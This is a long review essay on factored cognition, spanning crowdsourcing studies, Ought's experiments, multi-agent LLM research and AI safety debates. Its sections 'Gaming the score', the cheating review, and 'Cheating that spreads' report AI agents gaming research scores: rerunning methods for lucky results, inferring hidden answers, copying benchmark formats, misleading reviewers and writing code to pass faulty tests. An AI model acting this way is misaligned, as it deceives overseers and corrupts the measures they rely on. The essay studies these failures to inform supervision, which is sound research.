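An interface is what people working on one part need to know about another part. The interface between two of Simon's rooms is a temperature. The interface between an electric car's battery and the rest of the car includes the battery's size, weight, voltage and connectors. In mathematics, an interface can be the statement of a theorem, which people can use without reading the proof. A split works well when the parts need little information about each other and people know in advance what that information is.

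The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts, based on his experience in engineering, that problems can usually be split. He accepts that ten people can design a better and more complicated device than one person can. But members of the teams he worked on constantly had to explain things to one another, and they ended up with heavily overlapping understandings of the task. He says this is because "all abstractions are leaky". An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people use a part without knowing how it works, and it leaks when the details it leaves out turn out to matter. Byrnes expects that the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

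In his last engineering job, Byrnes often worked on the algorithms, laser, electronics and user requirements of the same project, though he wasn't the best person at any of them. He did this because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once someone understood what the users really needed.

Suppose a team is building a device that measures distance by timing a laser's reflection. The laser specialist has to supply a beam of a certain brightness, but no affordable laser is bright enough. Someone who also knew the software might suggest averaging a hundred reflections, which cuts the random noise to a tenth and makes a much weaker laser acceptable. The specialist was given only the required brightness, and nobody explained the trade-off between brightness and measuring time because nobody knew it would matter.

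Byrnes's account is one engineer's recollection, without a comparison group. Because the teams he describes did divide their work, it is better evidence against strict context limits than against dividing labour. It also suggests that good interfaces tend to come late in a project because people learn what has to pass between the parts by running into problems where the parts meet.

### When the parts aren't known yet

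The ulcer example shows why open-ended research is even harder to split. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium that lives in the stomach. A sensible division of the question would have included a team working on infection, but the evidence for including one came from the discovery. The finding also changed the question from how to reduce acid to how to kill the bacterium, and it solved a problem in another part of the field. Ulcers healed with acid-reducing drugs tended to return, and the remedy turned out to be an antibiotic rather than a better acid drug.

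Any list of subtasks can usefully include "look for other causes", but that subtask is not self-contained because it includes a large part of the original problem. Whoever takes it on has to know which causes the other teams have covered and what remains unexplained, and has to judge whether an odd result is worth following.

Aniket Kittur, who studies crowd work at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to systems in which a supervisor fixes the outline before anyone has read about the subject. "You don't just pick an arbitrary structure and fill-in the blanks," he said. He, Nathan Hahn and colleagues built the Knowledge Accelerator to avoid this. According to *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each collected information about one small part of a question, and none of them saw the whole. A machine-learning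 program grouped their findings, assigned new work accordingly and built up a structure for the final article.

The team tested it on 11 questions, such as how to unblock a bathroom drain and what to do about a PlayStation 3 with a solid yellow light. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results. Travel questions were the exception, probably because travel sites have commercial reasons to be good. An article cost about $100, and Kittur thought a plain list of findings might cost much less, so turning the pieces into coherent prose was evidently much of the cost.

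This is one of the more encouraging results for factored cognition, because nobody had to choose the right division at the start and the workers were not experts. But household advice is close to Simon's ideal case. One tip for clearing a drain rarely changes the meaning of another, so an article can be good even if its writers don't coordinate. The answers also already existed on the web. A good rating shows that people found the article useful, which is weaker evidence than testing whether the advice cleared the drain.

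### A clue in another document

Mysteries are a harder test, because a fact in one document can change what another document means. *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018) divided detective work into five steps: find the relevant documents, extract important facts, sort the facts into a profile of each suspect or place, choose the most likely profile, and write up the conclusion. Each worker did one step on one "context slice", a small set of related items such as documents that mention the same person. In the first step, a slice had at most 600 words. Several workers voted on or revised each result.

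The crowd solved two of the three mysteries. Five workers identified the girl who had trampled a flowerbed, and 76 solved a murder based on the board game Clue. The hardest mystery came from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. The crowd had to use 13 documents about four terrorists to work out where they would set off a bomb. By one vote, the 135 workers chose the New Jersey town where the bomb was stored over the correct answer, the New York Stock Exchange.

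The vote was very close, but the trouble began in the second step, when nobody extracted the fact that one of the terrorists worked at the Stock Exchange. Later workers threw out irrelevant material, but they couldn't restore a missing fact because they saw only what earlier workers had passed on. The crowd version that Li and colleagues tested had no way to go back and revise an earlier step. When they had earlier asked individuals to go through the same five steps alone, everyone working on the difficult mystery needed to make such a revision.

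*Dropping the Baton* (Li, Manns and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up study, varied how much each worker saw. Workers received one item at a time, three related items, or everything available at that step. The study used a version of the same terrorist plot, with ten relevant documents and five misleading ones.

| | One item | Three items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers used | 137 | 49 | 13 |
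| Relevant documents kept, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Misleading documents kept, out of 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Final answer | a flat in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

(The paper also gives a figure of one misleading document for the middle column, but twelve documents went on to the next step, which implies three.)

The first column shows how isolation led to errors. Two relevant documents mentioned terrorists only by their aliases, and a different document identified these names as aliases. Workers who saw one document at a time threw both out, which was reasonable given what they had read. They also missed the document about the Stock Exchange, so the correct answer could no longer be reached when the second step began.

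Workers who saw all the documents at once kept every relevant one but extracted fewer than half as many facts as workers who saw one at a time. More context helped people compare possible targets, but too much overwhelmed them when they had to read dense reports closely, so the best context limit seems to differ by step. The evidence is thin, since there was only one run per condition, on one mystery. With all the documents in one slice, the first step relied on three workers, two of whom wrote mostly meaningless explanations. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a committed analyst with all 15 documents would have done.

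The experimenters also gave some workers perfect input. When the two people writing the conclusion received a correct profile of the Stock Exchange, their account connected all six key facts. An account written from the crowd's own profile contained only one. The writers could do their job well but could not tell when their material was wrong. Most workers in the experiment assumed that what they received was correct, whereas expert analysts usually trace a claim back to the original document.

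These studies make Ought's results easier to interpret. Relay and Mosaic participants had to invent a division and work within it at the same time, so either task could have caused a failure. In these studies, the designers supplied the division, and the crowd workers still failed to carry the decisive fact from one step to the next. Ought's film-review judges failed in a similar way when the words that would have changed their minds were elsewhere in the review. But the crowd workers earned about the American minimum wage and many made little effort, so some of their errors had nothing to do with splitting.

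### Changing the plan halfway

Instead of following a fixed plan, workers can divide the task themselves, as they did in Mosaic and in an earlier crowdsourcing system called Turkomatic. 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2021), a set of notes on the Turkomatic study, reports that expert workers who divided and solved the tasks reached solutions quickly, and that the work succeeded whenever the person who requested it edited the plan. Li and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that ordinary crowd workers are not good at adapting a plan. These findings suggest, as Relay did, that whoever divides a task has to understand it first.

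*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, 2017) examined what happens when a plan turns out to be wrong. It compared workflows, which are fixed sequences of tasks with defined inputs and outputs, with teams whose members had roles and could talk to one another. According to 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers in workflows sometimes saw a better way to proceed but could not act on it. Workflows also encouraged them to think about their own step instead of the final product. Someone early in the sequence could make a design decision that was incompatible with a later step, and if one person dropped out, everyone after them had to wait.

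The workflows also had advantages. Teams with roles made inconsistent plans, did things in a poor order and left out essential steps that a workflow would have included, according to 1Cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* (2021). Some teams that started without a plan became too confused to work together. A fixed sequence is valuable when somebody knows the steps from doing the same kind of job before, as with the programming microtasks that raised developers' productivity. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong for routine work, though it fits research rather well.

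1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists practical remedies: a panic button for workers who think the task design is wrong, a way to return work to an earlier stage, managers who respond to both, and an explanation for everyone of the workflow's structure and assumptions. All of these could have helped CrowdIA's workers. But each one gives up some isolation, because a worker can't tell that the plan is wrong without knowing something about it, and a manager needs to understand most of the project to repair it.

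A more radical remedy is to let people reorganise the whole project as they learn. Bernstein (2017) describes a field study in which outsiders led temporary organisations of online workers, hired as needed, and could change the tasks, teams and hierarchy along the way. One group, led by a medical resident, worked on an app for sending patient information from an ambulance to the hospital. Another designed and manufactured a storytelling card game with its own app. Both groups did this work within six weeks, and crowdsourcing had not previously achieved such open-ended goals. Each project had a leader who knew its purpose and could change how the work was divided, but factored cognition has to work without such a leader.

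## What changed when AI systems became the workers

Ought used human participants because no AI system in 2019 could do their part of the work, but it also tried two small versions with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year. In one, the model split a question into subquestions, looked up each answer on Google and combined the results. For example, to answer "What role does the actress who played Martha Alston have in *Finding Nemo*?", the system first had to find the actress's name. Ought reported that the system answered about 30% of such questions correctly.

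The other trial used estimation questions, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog. A person might divide the frog's volume by a cell's volume. GPT-2 learned from such examples only when Ought wrote them in a rigid format, and even then its steps matched the human ones just 15% of the time. Some mismatches may have been sensible, since dividing the frog's mass by a cell's mass also works. Ought considered the two trials weak evidence that training models to split questions might be promising.

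### What isolation costs a model

By 2023, a language model could fill every role in a small decomposition tree. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model write a list of subquestions and gave each one to a fresh copy that saw nothing else. The model then updated the list with the answers and continued until it could answer the original question. For example, if the original question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, one copy might be asked only how many people were in Guster.

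They compared this with two methods that keep everything in a single text. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before it answers. In the other, it writes subquestions and answers them in the same text, so each answer can draw on everything above it. They tested every method on the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in isolation |
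|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to errors inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a biasing hint | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Answering the subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by about four percentage points compared with chain of thought. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, so isolated subquestions kept only a third of the benefit of chain of thought.

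The other rows measure faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning is what led to the answer. If someone cuts or corrupts the reasoning and the model still gives the same answer, the reasoning probably had little effect on the answer, so higher sensitivity to these changes is better. The last row covers cases such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, which can sway the model even if its reasoning never mentions the suggestion.

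The middle column helps separate the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of isolating them. Writing subquestions accounts for most of the added sensitivity to inserted errors. But it didn't protect against hints, and the model did worse with subquestions in one text than with ordinary chain of thought. Isolation did protect against hints, because a copy that sees only a question about Guster can't be influenced by the answer the user suggested. Hints still had some effect, presumably because the model saw the whole prompt when it wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer.

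The model had as much trouble writing self-contained subtasks as Relay players had. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to keep adding to their worked examples because the model wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. A loss of four points is still modest next to the twelvefold overhead in Mosaic, but the questions were easier to split, since many depended on a few separate facts rather than the overall meaning of a passage.

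### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took isolation to its extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks need $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Leading models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks.

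MAKER gave every move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them had three more votes than any other. If a single call is right with probability $p$, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, a required lead of $k$ votes gets the move right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}},$$

and the chance of getting all the moves right is this number multiplied by itself 1,048,575 times. The table works it out for three error rates.

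| Errors by a single call | Chance of a perfect run without voting | Chance with a lead of 3 | Lead needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically zero | 99.9% | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 34% | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | practically zero | practically zero | 8 |

Correcting for a tenfold increase in errors takes only a few more votes per move, but the voting has to happen after every move. At one error per 1,000 moves, a call that made 1,000 moves in a row would get them all right 37% of the time, and a call that made 10,000 would do so about once in 22,000 attempts. Nearly every 10,000-move sequence would contain a mistake, so a vote between whole sequences would have no correct majority.

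Ensembling had helped Ought's film-review judges much less, because most of them made the same mistake on the same step. GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes mostly fell on different moves each time. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times. They also threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since a long answer about a simple move usually means the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

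Nobody had to work out how to divide the task. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The standard strategy moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction, and makes the only other legal move on the turns in between. The subtasks are therefore completely self-contained, because the next move can be chosen from any position without knowing how the disks got there. A short computer program could do the whole job.

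Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only execution, which means carrying out a strategy, and not insight, which means finding one. In a preliminary version, agents also proposed ways to split a task and voted on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers, another task with well-known ways to split it. They leave open whether some important problems have no such division, or none that anyone can find with reasonable resources.

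### One agent or several

An AI agent is a model that can use tools and act over many steps, for example by searching the web or running code. A team of agents usually does more computing than a single agent, so a fair comparison has to allow both the same amount. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this by limiting how much text the models could write while thinking. On questions that require combining several facts, a single agent did as well as a team or better across three model families and five ways of organising the team.

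Their argument comes from information theory. Let $A$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that one worker has read, and $M$ the message the worker passes on. Then

$$I(A; M) \le I(A; C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. CrowdIA's workers ran into this when nobody passed on the fact that a terrorist worked at the Stock Exchange.

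The inequality describes what a perfect reader could learn, but real models often use long texts badly. Tran and Kiela found that teams could catch up once the single agent used its context poorly enough. The result is also compatible with MAKER's success. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next move depends only on the positions of the disks and the last move, so a handover loses no relevant information, and each call avoids reading a history of up to a million moves.

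*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) puts both costs into one model. A single agent becomes less reliable as it has more to read, while a team loses information in its notes. The paper also compares asking many copies of a model in parallel with giving one copy more time to think. Suppose a copy fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and in a share $\rho$ of cases all the copies succeed or fail together. Voting then can't reduce the errors below $\rho\varepsilon$. If more thinking can't reduce a single agent's errors below $\varepsilon_\infty$, a large enough group of copies wins when

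$$\rho\,\varepsilon < \varepsilon_\infty.$$

If the failure rate is 10% and a fifth of those failures are shared, voting levels off at a 2% error rate. That is better than an agent that levels off at 3%, but worse than one that reaches 1%.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled comparison of one agent with four kinds of team. All were tested on six sets of tasks, with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked alone and the system just joined their outputs. In the other three, they talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The changes in this table are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as 81%.

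| Task | One agent's score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On software repairs, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. On command-line tasks, agents working separately did 2% better than a single agent, while a team with a coordinator did 19% worse. Each set had only 20 tasks, so small differences mean little.

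Judging from the logs, financial analysis and Minecraft probably came out so differently because dividing the work helped only with the first. A single agent asked about a merger searched the news, then the company filings, and ran out of rounds before it had looked at much else. A team could look in several places at once. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe and put six blocks in place. The team used its budget on messages about this three-step job, giving one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which everyone could already see, while only the third agent did anything necessary.

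Dividing a fixed budget also leaves less for the work itself, as it did in Relay, because every agent has to read about the task before it can contribute. Using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If the pattern persists, fewer of these tasks will benefit from a team as single agents improve. But their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, and it is more useful for choosing between kinds of team than for predicting how well any of them will do.

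### Nine agents and one score

A team has more room to divide the work in research, since several ideas may be worth trying at once. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given nine Claude agents at Anthropic an open research problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to label the training examples. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

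The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's score}}.$$

The teacher is the weak model and the student is the strong model trained with its help. The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

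In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers were tuning existing ones, and because they could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. But the difference is far too large for tuning alone to explain easily, and several of the agents' ideas worked in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

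This was a divided search rather than factored cognition, because every agent had the whole problem, ran its own experiments and could have worked alone. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction, and the agents shared their findings and code. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

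In development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding, testing and analysing than when no sequence was prescribed. Without a prescribed sequence, an agent would often run a small experiment to test an assumption before committing to a full one. Giving agents a list of specific ideas written in advance also worked badly, because many ideas that sounded good did not work, and an agent without a list could change course after the first bad results. Retelny and colleagues had seen the same weakness in fixed workflows for people.

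Context limits were also a problem. The agents did best when each had a complete local copy of everyone's findings to browse. Keyword search was less useful because an agent needs a specific target before it can search. Wen and colleagues drew these lessons from many small runs and did not test them at full scale.

### Gaming the score

All nine agents were trying to raise a score that a computer could calculate, and they found ways to raise it without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data, such as the most common answer to a maths problem usually being right. Others repeated the same training many times and kept the luckiest result. Some used changes in their score to work out a few of the hidden answers. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which were correct, so they didn't need the weak teacher.

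Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers concluded that people should test any method the agents find on entirely new data.

Their own tests of this kind had mixed results. The best method also worked on maths and coding problems, but another worked only on maths. When they tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model with Anthropic's training system, the score improved by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect they adapted the method badly, and note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

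Anyone could check each method independently by measuring its score, without following the agent's reasoning. But the score only measured performance on one dataset, and the researchers wanted a method that works in general. Wen and colleagues expect that the hard part of such research will increasingly be designing measures that agents can't satisfy in the wrong way.

### A relay that works

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried to do that. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to two days.

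The set-up resembles Relay. After every attempt, the agent started again in a fresh session, and its only record of its own earlier work was a file of notes. It could also read a survey of previous research and the other agents' results, and the scores kept rising despite the restarts. Unlike a Relay player, each session finished a stable unit, in Simon's terms. This was a trained model with a score, which the next session could use without redoing the work.

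Several benchmarks (standard tests) measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed. It then combined the $n$ shares using the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of their product. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting one easy benchmark. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents, and a separate program did the scoring.

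Before training a model, the agent also had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. A second model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules or didn't match their description. A person could then find out what an agent had tried without repeating the work.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark. For the seven behaviours on which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours for a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of about 150 attempts.

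It is less clear how much the agents gained from dividing the search. Removing the shared forum lowered the score in one test from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each version ran only once. Starting five agents from different human ideas didn't help, although different starting directions had helped considerably in the earlier project. The two projects used different models and problems, so either finding may hold only in its own setting.

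A review of the 1,601 methods found cheating in 39. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

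A check can also miss harm done by an honest method. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, including its ability to follow instructions, and all ten reported methods passed. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall on its own could have been chance, because the test could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If falls and rises were equally likely, though, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. So the methods probably do some harm, which is easy to miss when checking them one at a time.

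The tasks also had to come with usable benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a type of failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

### Cheating that spreads

Sharing results helped these research teams, but it can also spread bad habits among agents. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

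Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated, as did 4% of those who could read a record of their teammates' work that contained only honest code. Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so nearly all of them appeared in the record as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. A reviewer who keeps bad results out of a research team's final report may therefore still fail to stop the method from spreading.

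Honest agents could use the same channel to warn others. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite reading a warning.

Vaid also tested what agents carry over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the handover removed most of the difference. However, these were programming tasks with one kind of fault, and Vaid had planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

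### Proofs that a computer can check

A team that writes formal proofs has a much better check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Suppose a team wants to prove that the square root of two is not a fraction. Someone can give another worker the auxiliary statement "if the square of a whole number is even, so is the number" to prove. That worker needs only the statement and the definitions in it, not the original problem. The rest of the team can use the statement as if it had already been proved, while Lean keeps track of what is still missing.

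A bad division wastes time but can't lead to a false result. If someone asks for a proof that every number whose square is divisible by 4 is itself divisible by 4, the worker will fail, because 2 is a counterexample. The team then has to find another route. Combining the pieces is also safe, because the checker confirms that they imply the main theorem. It also checks every step, so one error can't go unnoticed among a million correct steps, as it can in an obfuscated argument.

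Teams of agents have used this to do very large jobs. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to complete the computer-checked version and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

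These projects are much closer to research than the Towers of Hanoi, because the participants had to work out many details that the original proofs left to the reader. But mathematicians had already found the main ideas and divided them into theorems, while Relay's players had to do both themselves. People also still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This takes much less reading than checking the whole proof, but if a definition in the statement were wrong, even a flawless proof would not establish the intended result.

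### Short contexts by choice

AI agents no longer need anyone to cut research into fifteen-minute pieces. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, or eight to sixteen of Ought's fifteen-minute turns. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so this isn't a success rate for research in general. The rate also varies greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

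A long context can still make an agent unreliable, so some splitting will remain useful for getting the work done. But when one agent can read everything relevant and finish the job, a strict context limit mostly makes the result worse. The main reason to impose one is to make the agent easier to supervise.

The experiments suggest what a supervisor would gain. Isolated copies were much less susceptible to a misleading hint, and agents that inherited notes instead of a whole conversation were less likely to keep cheating. Meyerson and colleagues add that an agent with one tiny, well-defined job is easier to audit and has less opportunity to conspire with others, and that small models can do most such jobs. They did not test these safety claims. Isolation also has a safety drawback, because an honest worker who can't see a task's purpose can't object if that purpose is harmful.

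The loss in performance from splitting up work depends on the task. It was about four percentage points on short factual questions in 2023, and there was no loss in the Towers of Hanoi, but teams that split a sequence of dependent steps in Minecraft scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. In open-ended research, the agents benefited from browsing one another's findings, including ones they wouldn't have known to ask for.

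A supervisor can treat different roles differently. Chen and colleagues let their agents read widely but kept the scoring in a separate program with data the agents never saw. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer caught nearly every cheat, and the problem came from showing the rejected code to everyone else. It may therefore be better to let the workers see most of the problem, isolate the checkers, and control what goes into the shared record. This works only if a checker can judge a result without the worker's full context, which is easy for a formal proof and much harder for a claim about what a circuit does.

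## Do the human results show that hard thinking cannot be split?

People did so poorly in Ought's experiments that some AI safety researchers consider the question closed. To conclude from those results that nobody can split up hard thinking, a sceptic needs four premises:

1. The participants had a fair chance of succeeding.
2. They failed because of the splitting, rather than because of their skill or the way Ought ran the experiments.
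3. People would fail for the same reason on harder questions.
4. AI workers would fail for the same reason as people.

If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, though it could still be true. The best-known sceptics had made up their minds before they saw the results, and most of their case rests on other evidence.

### The evidence from companies

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued the sceptical case forcefully in 2022. He called his post a rant and warned that it conveyed his gut reactions, which are harsher than his considered views. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who ran Ought, replied that a deliberately one-sided post leaves other people to correct its mistakes.

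Wentworth's main evidence was ordinary working life. He suspected that most people who believe in splitting up cognitive work came straight from university, and that anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen employees knows better. HCH, Christiano's endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, looked to him like an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that everyone in the tree would be trying to help, but Wentworth answered that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help too. He thinks large organisations do badly because good interfaces are scarce. People rarely find a clean way to divide a problem that nobody has divided before, as Byrnes also concluded from his engineering teams.

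Another of Wentworth's examples is sandwiching, an experiment proposed by Ajeya Cotra. A person who lacks the expertise to solve a problem works with an AI model that has it, and the experimenter tests whether the two do as well as a human expert. Wentworth thought the result was predictable because business owners have hired lawyers for centuries. The owner knows what a contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect an owner who also knew the law to write a better contract than the pair. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could program. A commenter objected that sandwiching doesn't require anyone to split the problem, since the non-expert may use any method that works. The lawyer example illustrates how much can get lost between two people, but it rests on Wentworth's impression of how contracts turn out.

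Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, as production lines show. But a general strategy for making AI safe has to handle every subproblem, so it would fail if there were a single one that people couldn't divide without missing a crucial consideration. If 99 in 100 subproblems divide cleanly and a project contains 300, the chance that they all do is about 5%. This is a good argument against dividing everything, but a project could still divide most of the work and give the indivisible subproblem to one worker who sees the whole. Somebody would then have to supervise that worker in another way.

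One reader objected that companies obviously achieve things individuals can't. Wentworth replied that a hundred people get more done because they supply a hundred times the hours. For factored cognition, companies would have to achieve these things without anyone doing a large share of the thinking. Another reader offered a self-described crackpot rule from programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then produce ten times as much as one person, so each would be a tenth as productive as someone working alone. That would ruin most firms, but it might be worthwhile if the workers are cheap copies of an AI model. Christiano's weak version of the hypothesis requires only some gain from adding workers, so the inefficiency of companies counts mainly against the stronger versions.

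### Workers who live for a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had raised different objections in March 2018, before Relay began. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains his criticisms and Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagined workers who each live for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

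Hessian-free optimization is a method of training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes as the network's settings change. The full table of those changes, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million settings. The method gets the benefit of the table without writing it out. Yudkowsky picked it as an example because no everyday metaphor explains it well enough for someone to use it in a design. The workers could follow simple rules that together amounted to an intelligent program, but then the program would be doing the inventing, and the workers would not understand it.

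Yudkowsky thought this also undermined the case for safety. He compared the workers to the person in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, who knows no Chinese but produces fluent replies by following written rules for handling the characters. The whole system may understand Chinese, but the person inside can't use the language to order the food they like. Similarly, well-meaning workers who don't understand an optimisation method can't tell whether the larger system is using it for good or ill. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He planned to start with workers that aren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them only in ways that don't introduce a harmful search for results.

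The two also disagreed about where such a process would level off. Yudkowsky described a Go-playing network that chooses better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. Training a faster network on its output and repeating the process wouldn't get past that point, because the network gets no outside feedback on which moves are better. Christiano conceded that amplification can't beat letting a person think indefinitely, but expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

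A further objection concerned how to build the workers. A machine that imitated a person exactly would have only that person's properties, which Yudkowsky considered the most interesting part of the proposal. But imitating something exactly is harder than outperforming it. People are far more intelligent than a pocket calculator, yet they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A faithful imitation of a person might therefore require an AI system more capable, and more dangerous, than the person. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and hoped to rely on other ways of checking imperfect workers. This objection could be right even if thinking can be split without difficulty.

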